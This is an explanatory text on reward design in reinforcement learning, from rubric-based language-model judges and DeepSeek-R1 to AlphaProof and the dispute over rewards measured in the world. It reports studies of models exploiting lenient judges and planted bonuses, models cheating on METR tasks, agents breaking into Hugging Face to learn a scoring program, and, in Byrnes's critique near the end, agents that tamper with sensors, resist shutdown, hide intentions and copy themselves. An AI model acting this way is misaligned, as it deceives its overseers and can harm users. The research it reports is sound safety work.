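The assistants also have to check everything that matters. If none of them checks whether the novel copies an existing book, the agent writing it can easily earn a high reward by copying. Leike and colleagues suggested training another agent to point out what the list of checks omits. They left open whether small mistakes by one agent would lead to larger ones in the next, and proposed no experiment that would settle it.

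### Rubrics and language models as judges

Developers can avoid learned rewards when a program can check the answer, as DeepSeek did for mathematics and code when training its R1 model. Since 2025, developers have commonly used a language model to judge answers to open questions, such as requests for medical advice, against a *rubric*, a list of criteria written for each question.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each question. A judge model decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is

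$$r=\frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where c is 1 for a criterion that the answer meets and 0 otherwise, and w is the criterion's weight. Gunjal and colleagues gave essential criteria a weight of 1, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and the avoidance of a typical error 0.9. Take a question about chest pain with one criterion of each kind. An answer that urges the patient to get help at once (essential), uses plain language (optional) and avoids false reassurance (a typical error), but fails to ask how long the pain has lasted (important), earns 2.2/2.9, or about 0.76. In Go, a single criterion would be enough, whether the player won.

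In another version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one overall rating. This usually worked better. The table shows a small language model's scores on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, after different kinds of training.

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers, without a reward | 20.4% |
| Judge's overall rating, no rubric | 23.9% |
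| Judge's rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric by a language model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubric by a language model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

In the study's main comparison, rubrics improved HealthBench scores by up to 31% relative to direct ratings. But the same judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, supplied both the rewards and the test scores, so a model that had learned to exploit that judge would also have scored well. Exploiting the judge is a less likely explanation for the 7% relative gain on a multiple-choice science test.

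### When the judge is too easily satisfied

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained language models with GPT-4o-mini as judge and had three stronger models grade the same answers. Every 25 training steps, they checked the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had newly begun to credit. On medical questions, the share of these new credits that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. On science questions, it rose from 63% to 75%. With a stronger training judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

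In about a third of the cases where the judge wrongly gave credit, the criterion required two things and the answer contained only one. In others, the judge gave credit for a claim that was not in the answer, or for a mention of the right topic without the right fact. The stronger judge made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions, but about one seventh as often.

The rise and fall that Gao and colleagues found for reward models also appears with rubrics. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on medical rubrics, again with GPT-4o-mini as judge, and tested it on difficult HealthBench questions. A stronger judge, which cost 20 times as much, graded the same answers. The score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% after 240 training steps and then declined, while the score from GPT-4o-mini climbed to 72%. If GPT-4o-mini had only been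 too generous by a fixed amount, the two scores would have risen and fallen together. In science, the stronger judge's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak.

In these experiments, nobody knows in advance which faults the judge has. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore added a known fault in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They gave a bonus of 0.5 to any answer with a chosen feature, such as certain words or praise of itself. In six of eight runs, the language model learned to exploit the bonus. A model trained on medical questions with a bonus for self-praise scored 36.1% on HealthBench, compared with 47.4% without the bonus and 42.8% before training.

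Exploitation began sooner when the feature was already more common in good answers. In training on instructions, the favoured words were slightly more common in good answers, and the model was exploiting them by step 116. Self-praise was more common in bad answers, and the model began exploiting it only at step 478. A harmless-looking preference that usually goes with quality may therefore be the easiest for a model to learn to exploit.

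### When the rubric leaves something out

A stronger judge can't correct a rubric that omits part of what people want. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original medical model with the one trained under the stronger judge. Judges given the rubric preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of questions, but without the rubric, the same judges preferred the original model's answer on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher than the original's for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

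The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9% for being correct or leaving something out. Listing every way an answer could mislead is much harder than listing facts it should mention. During training the answers grew longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. Mahmoud and colleagues note that this is only a correlation. They also ran each training set-up just once, and their reference judges were language models too, though these agreed with human experts about as well as experts agree with each other.

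The model trained under the stronger judge improved on HealthBench throughout training. But HealthBench also grades by rubric, and 76% of its weight rewards the presence of something in the response, so a higher score doesn't rule out the faults that the judges without a rubric found. The same limit applies to the HealthBench gains of Gunjal and colleagues.

Yang and colleagues tried to make a rubric harder to exploit by leaving out a random 30% to 50% of its criteria at each training step. A model that opens every answer with a bulleted list may satisfy "well organised" every time, but it is no longer rewarded for it every time. All answers to the same question are still scored on the same criteria, so they can be compared fairly. Late in training, leaving out about half the criteria raised the average score from the stronger judge from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4%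 in science. The peak score hardly changed, and in science the score still fell 16 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points when all the criteria were kept.

If two criteria are nearly the same, leaving out half the criteria at random removes both only about a quarter of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria together, which improved the stronger judge's scores further. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faults in the rubrics before training begins. Developers could combine this with random omission.

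Rubrics can also add to a reward that a program computes. A program that checks only the final number in a mathematical solution gives full reward even if the reasoning is bad. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalise faulty steps in the solution.

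## Proofs and software tests as rewards, 2022 to 2026

Some tasks outside games also end in a result that a program can check. A proof written in a formal language is valid or invalid, and software passes or fails its tests. Neither check needs a human judge or a reward model, so a learner can practise for as long as there are computers to run it. Someone first has to put the task into a checkable form, and for DeepMind's proof program AlphaProof, that preparation used more computing power than the main training.

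### Matrix multiplication as a game for one player

In 2022 DeepMind gave a version of AlphaZero the problem of multiplying two matrices (rectangular tables of numbers) with as few multiplications of single numbers as possible. The usual method for two 2-by-2 matrices takes eight, but in 1969 Volker Strassen found one that takes seven.

Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, turned the search for such algorithms into a game. The game starts from a three-dimensional table, called a tensor, that records which products are added to form each entry of the answer. In the 2-by-2 case, the first entry is a₁b₁ + a₂b₃, where the a's come from the first matrix and the b's from the second. The table therefore has a 1 at the position for a₁, b₁ and the first entry, and another at the position for a₂, b₃ and the first entry.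 It has eight ones in total and zeros everywhere else.

On each move the player chooses one multiplication, such as (a₁ + a₄) × (b₁ + b₄), and decides which entries of the answer will use the result. The game then subtracts the contribution of that multiplication from the table S:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} - u \otimes v \otimes w$$

The vector u lists how much of each entry of the first matrix goes into the multiplication, v does the same for the second matrix, and w lists where the result goes. Once the table contains only zeros, the moves together form a correct method for multiplying any two matrices of that size.

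Each move earns a reward of −1, so the usual method has a return of −8 and Strassen's has −7. If a game reaches its move limit with numbers left in the table, the agent receives a further penalty equal to an upper bound on the number of multiplications still needed. For example, if a game stops after 12 moves and the remainder needs at most 5 more multiplications, the return is −17. The penalty ensures that the agent never gains by letting a game reach its limit, as it could in DeepMind's 2017 StarCraft II experiments.

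The program, AlphaTensor, kept AlphaZero's combination of network and tree search. But it had no opponent, so a game could end without a winner, and for most matrix sizes it had more than 10¹² possible moves. Fawzi and colleagues therefore also gave it examples to imitate. They made 5 million by choosing moves at random and adding up their contributions to get a table with a known solution, which is easier than finding the moves that empty a given table. Training on these examples and the real problem together worked much better than training on either alone.

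AlphaTensor's search also took more risk than AlphaZero's, because it used optimistic estimates of the return instead of average ones. This suited the task because AlphaTensor needed to find only one good multiplication method, however many poor ones came before it, while a Go program needs to win often.

Multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices by applying Strassen's method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaTensor found a method that takes 47, the first improvement in 50 years, but it works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1 and 1 + 1 = 0. Applying the method repeatedly to the blocks of larger matrices increases the saving. Multiplying two 1,024-by-1,024 matrices this way takes 47⁵, or about 229 million, multiplications instead of 49⁵, or about 282 million. In ordinary arithmetic, AlphaTensor reduced the count for a 4-by-5 matrix times a 5-by-5 matrix from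 80 to 76. *Fast Matrix Multiplication Without Tears* (2023) points out that these results required a rather complex network and several phases of training.

The number of multiplications is only a proxy for running time on a real computer. In another experiment, Fawzi and colleagues ran each finished method on a chip and subtracted a multiple of the running time from the reward. AlphaTensor then found a method that used 49 multiplications and more additions than Strassen's, yet ran faster because the chip's software could combine the operations efficiently. Methods tuned to either an Nvidia chip or a Google chip did less well on the other.

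Researchers have used similar rewards to refute conjectures about graphs, which are networks of points and lines. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (Chen and Jiang, 2026) describes a learner that builds a graph by adding and removing lines. If the conjecture is that some quantity never exceeds a limit, the main reward is the amount by which the graph's value exceeds that limit. A program can compute this for any graph, and a single graph over the limit refutes the conjecture.

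### AlphaProof and the Lean proof checker

Most mathematics can't be scored by a number to minimize, but a proof can be checked step by step. Lean is a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs so that a program can verify them. A user proves a statement by applying *tactics*, short commands that each transform what remains to be shown. For example, one tactic splits the task of proving "P and Q" into proving P and proving Q. When nothing remains to be shown, Lean's core, called the kernel, checks the complete proof. In AlphaProof, the kernel's check supplies the reward, as the program that counts the finished board does in Go.

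*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward of −1 for each tactic, which favours short proofs. If a proof splits into parts, only the longest part counts towards the return. A split into parts of 6 and 6 tactics therefore has a return of −6 from that point, while a split into 1 and 11 has a return of −11. This encourages the program to divide a problem into parts of similar difficulty.

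Lean has a placeholder called *sorry*, which stands in for a missing proof. A learner could have used it to finish every problem in one step, so DeepMind's software rejects any tactic that uses it. Once a proof is finished, the software separately checks that it relies only on Lean's three standard axioms.

AlphaProof's network has 3 billion weights. It first learned to predict text and computer code, and then to imitate about 300,000 steps from proofs that people had written in Lean. After that it searched for proofs of its own and learned from them, much as AlphaZero learned from its games. AlphaZero also learned from the losing side, but DeepMind discarded AlphaProof's failed attempts. A lost game shows that the loser played worse, but a search may fail only because it was stopped too soon.

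Every game of Go starts from the same empty board, and self-play supplies all the other positions. Proving has no such starting point, so AlphaProof needed a huge supply of statements. The training software picked a statement and randomly assigned AlphaProof to prove or disprove it, so false statements were useful too. It favoured statements that AlphaProof had solved in only some recent attempts, much as one of AlphaStar's matchmaking rules favoured matches with uncertain results.

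### Translating problems into Lean

People have written far more mathematics in ordinary language than in Lean, so DeepMind trained a version of its language model Gemini to translate problems into Lean, starting from about 2,500 that experts had translated by hand. The model turned roughly 1 million problems into about 80 million Lean statements, many of them different versions of the same problem. Over the project, translation took about 100,000 days of computing on a single tensor processor, compared with 80,000 for the main reinforcement learning.

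Lean can verify a proof, but it can't check whether the statement means what its author intended. For example, a Lean translation of the conjecture that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes might omit "greater than 2". The number 2 is then a counterexample, and Lean correctly accepts a disproof that has no bearing on the real conjecture. A translation can also contain assumptions that contradict each other, which makes any conclusion provable. Hubert and colleagues found both kinds of error in miniF2F, a public collection of Lean problems for testing provers, and had to correct the collection before using it.

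Such errors do little harm in training, because even a wrong translation is a valid statement to prove or disprove. They matter when someone wants the answer to a particular question. Experts checked the translator's first attempts at translating 50 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, and judged 60% correct. The share was 81% in algebra but only 33% in combinatorics, the study of counting and arrangements.

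### The 2024 olympiad

DeepMind stopped training AlphaProof before the organisers released the 2024 olympiad problems. Experts then translated the five non-geometry problems into formal versions by hand, after the judges had said they were mainly interested in whether the program could solve those versions. One combinatorics problem was so awkward to translate that the experts didn't succeed within the first day.

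Four of these problems required an answer as well as a proof, such as all functions with a certain property. Gemini generated 500 possible answers for each. AlphaProof spent up to ten minutes on each answer and disproved 99% of the wrong ones for the first problem and 98% for the second, but only 7% for the sixth.

If every attempt at a hard problem fails, AlphaProof has no success to learn from, like DeepMind's agent at Montezuma's Revenge. Gemini therefore wrote hundreds of thousands of variants of the problem, including simpler and more general ones, and AlphaProof trained on these together with the original. On past olympiad problems outside geometry, AlphaProof solved 43.7% with 12 hours of searching on one processor per problem, and 58.3% with training on variants for the equivalent of 500 processor-days. Even then, it solved only about a fifth of the combinatorics problems.

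AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including Problem 6, which only five human contestants solved. Each solution took two to three days, far longer than contestants have. It failed on both combinatorics problems. Another DeepMind system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Two mathematicians, Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, gave all four solutions full marks, for a total of 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. Google DeepMind (2024) announced the result on 25 July.

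### DeepSeek-R1 and rewards for right answers

Language models usually reason in ordinary language, which Lean can't check, but a program can still compare the final answer with the correct one. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained mainly in this way, in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The company started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had only learned to predict text, and trained it on questions with known answers.

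The model received two rewards of equal weight, neither of which depended on how it reasoned. The accuracy reward for a mathematics problem was 1 if the final answer was correct and 0 if it was wrong. For programming problems, the accuracy reward came from running the model's code on tests. The format reward was for putting the reasoning and the answer between the right markers, which let the grading program find the answer.

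The training method, called Group Relative Policy Optimization, has no value function. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and each answer's *advantage* A measures how much better its reward r is than the group's:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where G is the number of answers in the group and std is the standard deviation, a measure of how far the rewards spread. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. DeepSeek used groups of 16, but four are enough for an example. If each type of reward is worth 1, the mean below is 1 and the standard deviation is about 0.71.

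| Answer | Correct | Right format | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | yes | yes | 2 | +1.41 |
| second | no | yes | 1 | 0 |
| third | no | yes | 1 | 0 |
| fourth | no | no | 0 | −1.41 |

Later in training, the model nearly always gets the format right. The rewards in the same group would then be 2, 1, 1 and 1, and the advantages would be +1.73 for the correct answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. The format reward adds the same amount to every answer, so it doesn't affect the advantages.

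In a group of 16 with only one correct answer, the correct answer has an advantage of +3.87 and the others −0.26. If 15 are correct, each of them gets only +0.26, so a correct answer counts for much more when correct answers are rare. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. The group's mean serves as the baseline, as the estimated value of the position did in AlphaGo's training. Guo and colleagues argue that a value network would be hard to train here, because a model that reasons at length may contradict or revise what it wrote earlier.

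For each answer, training tries to increase

$$\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

where ρ is the current model's probability of writing the answer divided by that of the slightly older copy that wrote it. The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε at 0.2, a good answer brings no further gain once it has become 20% more likely. DeepSeek used a much looser limit of 10 in the first stage of reinforcement learning for its later model, R1. The last term is a small Kullback-Leibler penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model.

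R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps. Each step used 32 questions with 16 answers to each, for a total of about 5.3 million answers, compared with 4.9 million games in AlphaGo Zero's first run. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students, R1-Zero's share of correct answers rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses also grew much longer, and it checked its work and tried other approaches more often.

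R1-Zero had an advantage over AlphaGo Zero because it had been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code before it received any reward. It could already solve some of the problems, so it had successes to learn from. The web pages in its training data also included many answers written by OpenAI's models, though DeepSeek says it did not add them on purpose.

### Why DeepSeek avoided a reward model for reasoning

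Guo and colleagues avoided neural reward models for reasoning because they had found that such models are prone to reward hacking in long training runs. Retraining the reward model would also have required more computing and complicated the process. Their math problems all had a number, an expression or an equation as the answer. They left out proofs because proofs written in ordinary language are difficult to check.

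R1-Zero's answers were often hard to read, and it sometimes switched between Chinese and English while reasoning. DeepSeek therefore trained R1 in several stages, using examples of readable reasoning and a reward for the share of words in the right language. The language reward slightly lowered R1's performance, but people preferred the results.

R1 also had to handle requests such as creative writing, and DeepSeek did use reward models for these. It added them only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage, because longer training against them could lead to reward hacking. During that stage, R1's score on ArenaHard, a test in which a language model judges answers to open questions, rose from 75.6 to 92.3, while its AIME score rose only from 78.1% to 79.8%. But DeepSeek had trained one of the reward models on comparisons made with a prompt in ArenaHard's format, and this similarity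 may explain part of the ArenaHard gain.

DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on larger software projects, even though tests can check them, because running the tests took too long. Its R1 model was not much better at such work than DeepSeek's earlier model.

### A model that sets its own tasks

DeepSeek still needed tens of thousands of questions with known answers. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to invent the questions as well as answer them. Each task consists of a short program, an input and the program's output for that input. The model sees two of the three and must supply the third.

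Suppose the program adds up the digits of a number. Given the input 347, the model has to work out the output, 14. Given the output 14, it has to find an input that produces it, such as 59. In the third kind of task, it has to write the program from examples of inputs and outputs. The researchers run the code in Python to check whether each proposed task works and whether the answer is right.

For proposing a task, the model receives

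$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar r = 0 \text{ or } \bar r = 1\\ 1-\bar r & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where r̄ is the share of its own attempts that solve the task. If it solves a task in seven of eight attempts, the proposal earns 0.125, and if it solves it in one of eight, 0.875. A task that it always or never solves earns nothing. Zhao and colleagues describe this as a reward for moderate difficulty, but the formula pays most for tasks that the model can only just solve.

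Training on these programming tasks also improved the model's scores on mathematics tests. Two versions with 7 billion weights gained an average of 10.9 and 15.2 percentage points, while models that other researchers had trained on human-written programming problems gained 0.65. On mathematics and programming together, the better version beat earlier models trained on human-written questions by 1.8 points. All these models had already learned from human text, so "zero data" refers only to the last stage of training.

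Running Python code can verify an answer, but it doesn't show whether a task is worth learning from or whether the model's reasoning is acceptable. When Zhao and colleagues trained the 8-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3.1, it occasionally produced reasoning they found alarming, and they called for more work on safety in this kind of training.

### From 5% to 97.6% in fourteen months

Models have since improved very quickly on questions whose answers a program can check. The research institute Epoch AI publishes FrontierMath, a set of original mathematics problems, the hardest of which are in Tier 4. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6%. Astra then solved the last problem no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

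The second score comes from a revised set of 43 problems, so the two figures are not exactly comparable. In June 2026 Epoch published corrections to 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Specialists had written the problems, and the answers were supposed to be beyond dispute. If a developer trained a model on a problem with a wrong answer, the reward would favour that answer and penalise the right one.

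The rise fits DeepSeek's results from rewarding correct answers, but it doesn't prove that this kind of training was the main cause. Newer models may also have more weights, better training data, more time to reason and better tools, and OpenAI has not disclosed how much each contributed to Astra's score.

### When the tests are wrong

The rules of Go define what winning means, so a program that follows them can't be wrong about the winner. Software tests check only a sample of what a program should do. If a sorting program is tested on only three lists, it can pass by storing the answers to those three, and it will then fail on every other list. A test can also be too strict, for example by requiring an exact error message that the task never mentioned.

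DeepSeek created its own tests for 7,655 problems from two programming-contest websites, because the sites had not published theirs. It had a language model write programs that generate tests, used past contestants' correct solutions to remove invalid tests, and kept the tests that exposed incorrect solutions. Tests chosen this way catch mistakes that people have already made, but a model in training may make different ones.

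In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 tasks in which a model has to fix a fault in real software. It examined 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 tasks, or at least 16% of the whole set. Models had also seen some of the problems during training. OpenAI concluded that the set no longer measured coding ability well. It also audited SWE-bench Pro, another set of software tasks, in 2026. Together, the two audits show that tests can accept wrong work as well as reject correct work.

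SWE-bench Verified tests finished models, but DeepSeek trained R1 on about 8,000 similar tasks, each with a description of a fault, the faulty code and a set of tests. Flawed tests would do more damage in training than in evaluation. Suppose a model writes 16 solutions, four of them correct, but the tests require a function name that only one of the four uses. That solution gets an advantage of +3.87. The other three correct solutions get −0.26, the same as the 12 wrong ones, so training makes them less likely.

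### Passing the test without doing the task

A model may find a way around even a test that correctly grades every honest attempt. A model that writes software often works on the same computer as its tests. It may be able to read the expected answers, change the tests or write code that detects when it is being tested.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. It estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the attempts in which the model had cheated. METR did not regard these figures as robust, and it considers any estimate above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks.

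In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR later concluded that the agents seemed to have done so mainly to find out how the scoring program worked.

Developers can protect tests better, for example by keeping them on a separate computer. DeepMind took a similar precaution when it blocked the *sorry* placeholder in Lean. But Lean checks every proof with the same small core, while each software project has its own tests, files and tools, and a model may be able to exploit any of them to earn the reward without doing the task.

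### Research that no program can grade

Hubert and colleagues note that AlphaProof works within a fixed library of mathematical concepts. Research mathematicians also invent new concepts and decide which questions are worth asking. Lean can check a proof of a dull theorem as easily as a proof of an important one, so a reward based only on whether Lean accepts a proof does not train a program to favor important theorems.

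In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on whole research projects in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

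Two projects are a very small sample, and the authors were judging work on questions they had already answered in their own way. Still, engineering is the part of research that programs can check most easily, since they can detect whether code runs and whether an experiment finishes. The authors had to judge whether the experiment answered the question, and no one has written a program that could have done so.

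## The dispute over rewards measured in the world, 2021 to 2026

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, think rewards for open-ended tasks can come from measuring what happens after the agent acts. A health assistant's reward would depend on its user's heart rate and sleep, and a language tutor's on its student's exam results. Critics reply that a capable agent trained this way would learn to control the measurements.

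### "Reward is enough"

The proposal grew out of *Reward is enough* (2021), in which Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton made the broader argument that maximising a reward in a rich environment is enough to produce the abilities people call intelligence, such as perception, memory, language and planning. They reasoned that even a simple goal takes many skills in a complicated world. A squirrel that maximises the food it eats has to recognise good nuts, choose where to bury them, remember the places and keep other squirrels from stealing them. Memory needs no separate reward, because a squirrel that forgets where it buried its nuts eats less.

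AlphaGo Zero fits this argument on a small scale, since it rediscovered standard corner sequences with no reward except for winning. The StarCraft II agent that DeepMind trained without human games fits it less well, because after 10 billion steps it was still weaker than the easiest built-in player. But the hypothesis sets no limit on how much practice an agent may need, so this failure can't refute it.

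The main objection is that the hypothesis doesn't specify which reward a designer should use. In another of the 2021 examples, a kitchen robot maximises cleanliness. It would need perception, memory and some understanding of people to keep the kitchen clean, but much the same skills to keep the family out. Under the hypothesis, the robot would be capable in both cases.

Sometimes a designer's goal can't serve as the reward at all. *Reward Is Not Enough* gives the example of a young bird learning to sing. "Singing well" is a complicated idea, and the bird's genes would somehow have to locate it in the brain and mark it as desirable. "Don't die" can't serve as the reward either, because an animal that has died can't learn from it, so animals had to evolve stand-ins such as pain and hunger.

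### A task that no Markov reward can express

Standard reinforcement learning uses *Markov* rewards, which may depend only on the current state, the action and the next state. The result of a Go game qualifies, because a program can work out who won from the finished board alone. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that some tasks have no suitable Markov reward.

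One of their examples has two states and two actions, and the agent should take each action in exactly one state. In a simplified version, an agent walks through two rooms and presses a red or a green button in each. The designer wants one red and one green, in either order. Suppose the first room pays r₁ for red and g₁ for green, and the second pays r₂ and g₂. The two acceptable routes earn r₁ + g₂ and g₁ + r₂, while the two unacceptable ones earn r₁ + r₂ and g₁ + g₂. But

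$$(r_1+g_2)+(g_1+r_2)=(r_1+r_2)+(g_1+g_2)$$

If each acceptable route earns 10, the two unacceptable routes earn 20 in total, so at least one of them earns 10 or more. No choice of the four numbers makes both acceptable routes earn more than either unacceptable one.

The designer can solve this problem by having the second room's state record which button the agent pressed in the first, then rewarding the agent for pressing the other one. The same solution works for another of the paper's examples, in which an agent on a grid should always move in the same direction but its state contains only its position. Abel and colleagues leave out rewards that depend on the whole history, partly because the number of possible histories grows quickly with their length.

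They also tested how often such tasks occur by generating random tasks, each a list of acceptable policies, mostly for environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some of the tasks had no suitable Markov reward. Their algorithm efficiently finds a reward whenever one exists, but it needs the list of acceptable policies first. With four states and three actions, there are only 3⁴ = 81 policies to sort. Nobody could make such a list for a clinic, so the algorithm doesn't remove the difficulty that Leike and colleagues described in 2018.

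Another of the paper's theorems, which matters more for real tasks, shows that a task may have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both. A designer therefore needs to know where the agent will operate.

These results only slightly weaken *Reward is enough*. Its hypothesis requires only that some reward leads to intelligence, while Abel and colleagues show that some tasks have no Markov reward. Singh and Precup co-wrote both papers.

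### Measuring consequences

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) accept that the methods behind AlphaGo and AlphaStar did not carry over from simulators with precisely defined rewards to open-ended problems. Language models trained on human text and preferences handled those problems instead. But they think such training limits how good a model can become. An expert who rates a health assistant's advice before anyone follows it rewards whatever looks good to them, so the assistant can't learn a better strategy that the expert underrates.

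AlphaGo's move 37 is a good example in favor of rewards measured in the world. A person rating moves one at a time would probably have given it a low score, but AlphaGo's reward depended only on who won the game.

Silver and Sutton therefore propose *grounded* rewards, which come from the environment after the agent has acted. They list dozens of examples, including profit, exam results, energy consumption and crop yields. People can still supply some of these rewards. A person's report that a cake they ate was tasty measures a consequence, whereas an expert's opinion of the recipe does not.

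Silver and Sutton propose a neural network that combines several measurements into one reward, because a single measurement would be a poor guide to what a user wants. The network takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment. For the request "improve my fitness", it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps walked. The agent learns from this reward, and the user adjusts the network by reporting how satisfied they are. Silver and Sutton hope that a little human feedback will support a great deal of learning, but they only sketch the idea and report no experiment.

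### The fitness coach, with numbers

Suppose the coach's reward for a day uses only steps and sleep:

$$r = a\,\frac{\text{steps}}{10{,}000} + b\,\frac{\text{hours of sleep}}{8}$$

The network starts with a and b both at 0.5. A moderate plan that gets the user to 8,000 steps and 8 hours of sleep earns 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9. A punishing plan with 20,000 steps and 4 hours of sleep earns 1.0 + 0.25 = 1.25, so the coach learns to recommend the punishing plan. The exhausted user complains, and the network changes a to 0.2 and b to 0.8. The moderate plan now earns 0.96 and the punishing one 0.8, so the feedback has corrected a poor mixture, as Silver and Sutton intend.

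As with the result of a Go game, a program can collect the readings without a judge, at almost no cost. They also arrive every day, so the reward is fairly dense.

But steps and sleep don't cover everything the user means by fitness, and a coach could ruin someone's knees while both numbers improved. The user may also sleep badly for reasons unrelated to the coach, such as a neighbour's barking dog. The user will age, fall ill or buy a different tracker, which changes what the readings mean.

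Practice in the world is slow and can hurt people. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days, and one user would need more than 13,000 years to provide that many days of readings. A million users could provide them in five days, but a bad policy would then reach a million people at once. Silver and Sutton suggest that the agent could learn a model of how its advice affects the user and use it to plan, which should reduce the number of real trials. They also consider the slowness a possible safety benefit, because it limits how fast such systems can improve themselves.

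A Spanish exam, another of their examples, is harder for a tutor to falsify if outside examiners set and mark it. But results come only every few months, and a tutor could teach so narrowly to the exam that the student still couldn't hold a conversation.

Robots have already learned from rewards measured in the real world. The grasping robots that Ibarz and colleagues described checked for themselves whether they were holding anything, and eventually succeeded in 96% of their grasps. But this check measured almost exactly what the researchers wanted, and no user had to adjust it. The experiment supports learning from real consequences but doesn't test the adjustable reward, which is the disputed part of the proposal.

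### Byrnes's reply

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of reinforcement learning agents, agrees that the most powerful future AI will probably have more in common with MuZero than with today's language models. But in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2025) argues that Silver and Sutton's rewards would produce an agent that is indifferent to people and cooperates only as long as it benefits.

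He starts with ways to cheat the fitness coach's reward. The agent could attach the user's step counter to a paint shaker. In the example above, 100,000 false steps with 8 hours of sleep would earn 2.0 + 0.8 = 2.8, even after the user's correction. If the designer stops counting at 10,000 steps, the agent still earns 1.0 for the false steps, as much as it would for getting the user to walk that far, which is probably harder. Byrnes adds that an agent could drug the user to lengthen sleep, or force the user to exercise and prevent anyone from turning it off. An agent rewarded for Spanish results in five years could steal money in case it proved useful, or bribe the examiner. To do most of this, an agent would need far more power over its surroundings than a fitness app has, but Silver and Sutton are describing agents that surpass people.

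Byrnes then considers the network that adjusts the mixture. He imagines it choosing weights for 100 measurements, guided by two buttons marked "good" and "bad". If every mixture rewards something dangerous, choosing cleverly among them doesn't help. The button presses are a measurement too, so an agent could get more reward by forcing the user to press "good".

Byrnes also doubts that developers can keep repairing rewards by trial and error. They train an agent, see what it does, change the reward and try again. OpenAI could have dealt with the circling boat in CoastRunners this way. He expects the method to work for quite a while. But an agent good enough at planning will foresee that its developers may shut it down or change it, and will plan around that possibility as it would any other obstacle. It might hide its intentions or copy itself to another computer.

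Even if the reward function is right, the agent may decide to change it. Agents of this type judge a plan by their value function, which is only a learned estimate of reward and may be badly wrong about a plan unlike anything tried before. Normally the agent carries out the plan, receives the real reward and corrects the estimate. If the plan was to alter its own reward function, the correction comes too late. Byrnes compares this to people who never try an addictive drug because they expect addiction to be bad, even though the drug would be rewarding. Some alcoholics take medicine that makes drinking unpleasant, which in effect changes their reward. That is good for them, but if an AI system did something similar, its designer could no longer predict what it would end up pursuing.

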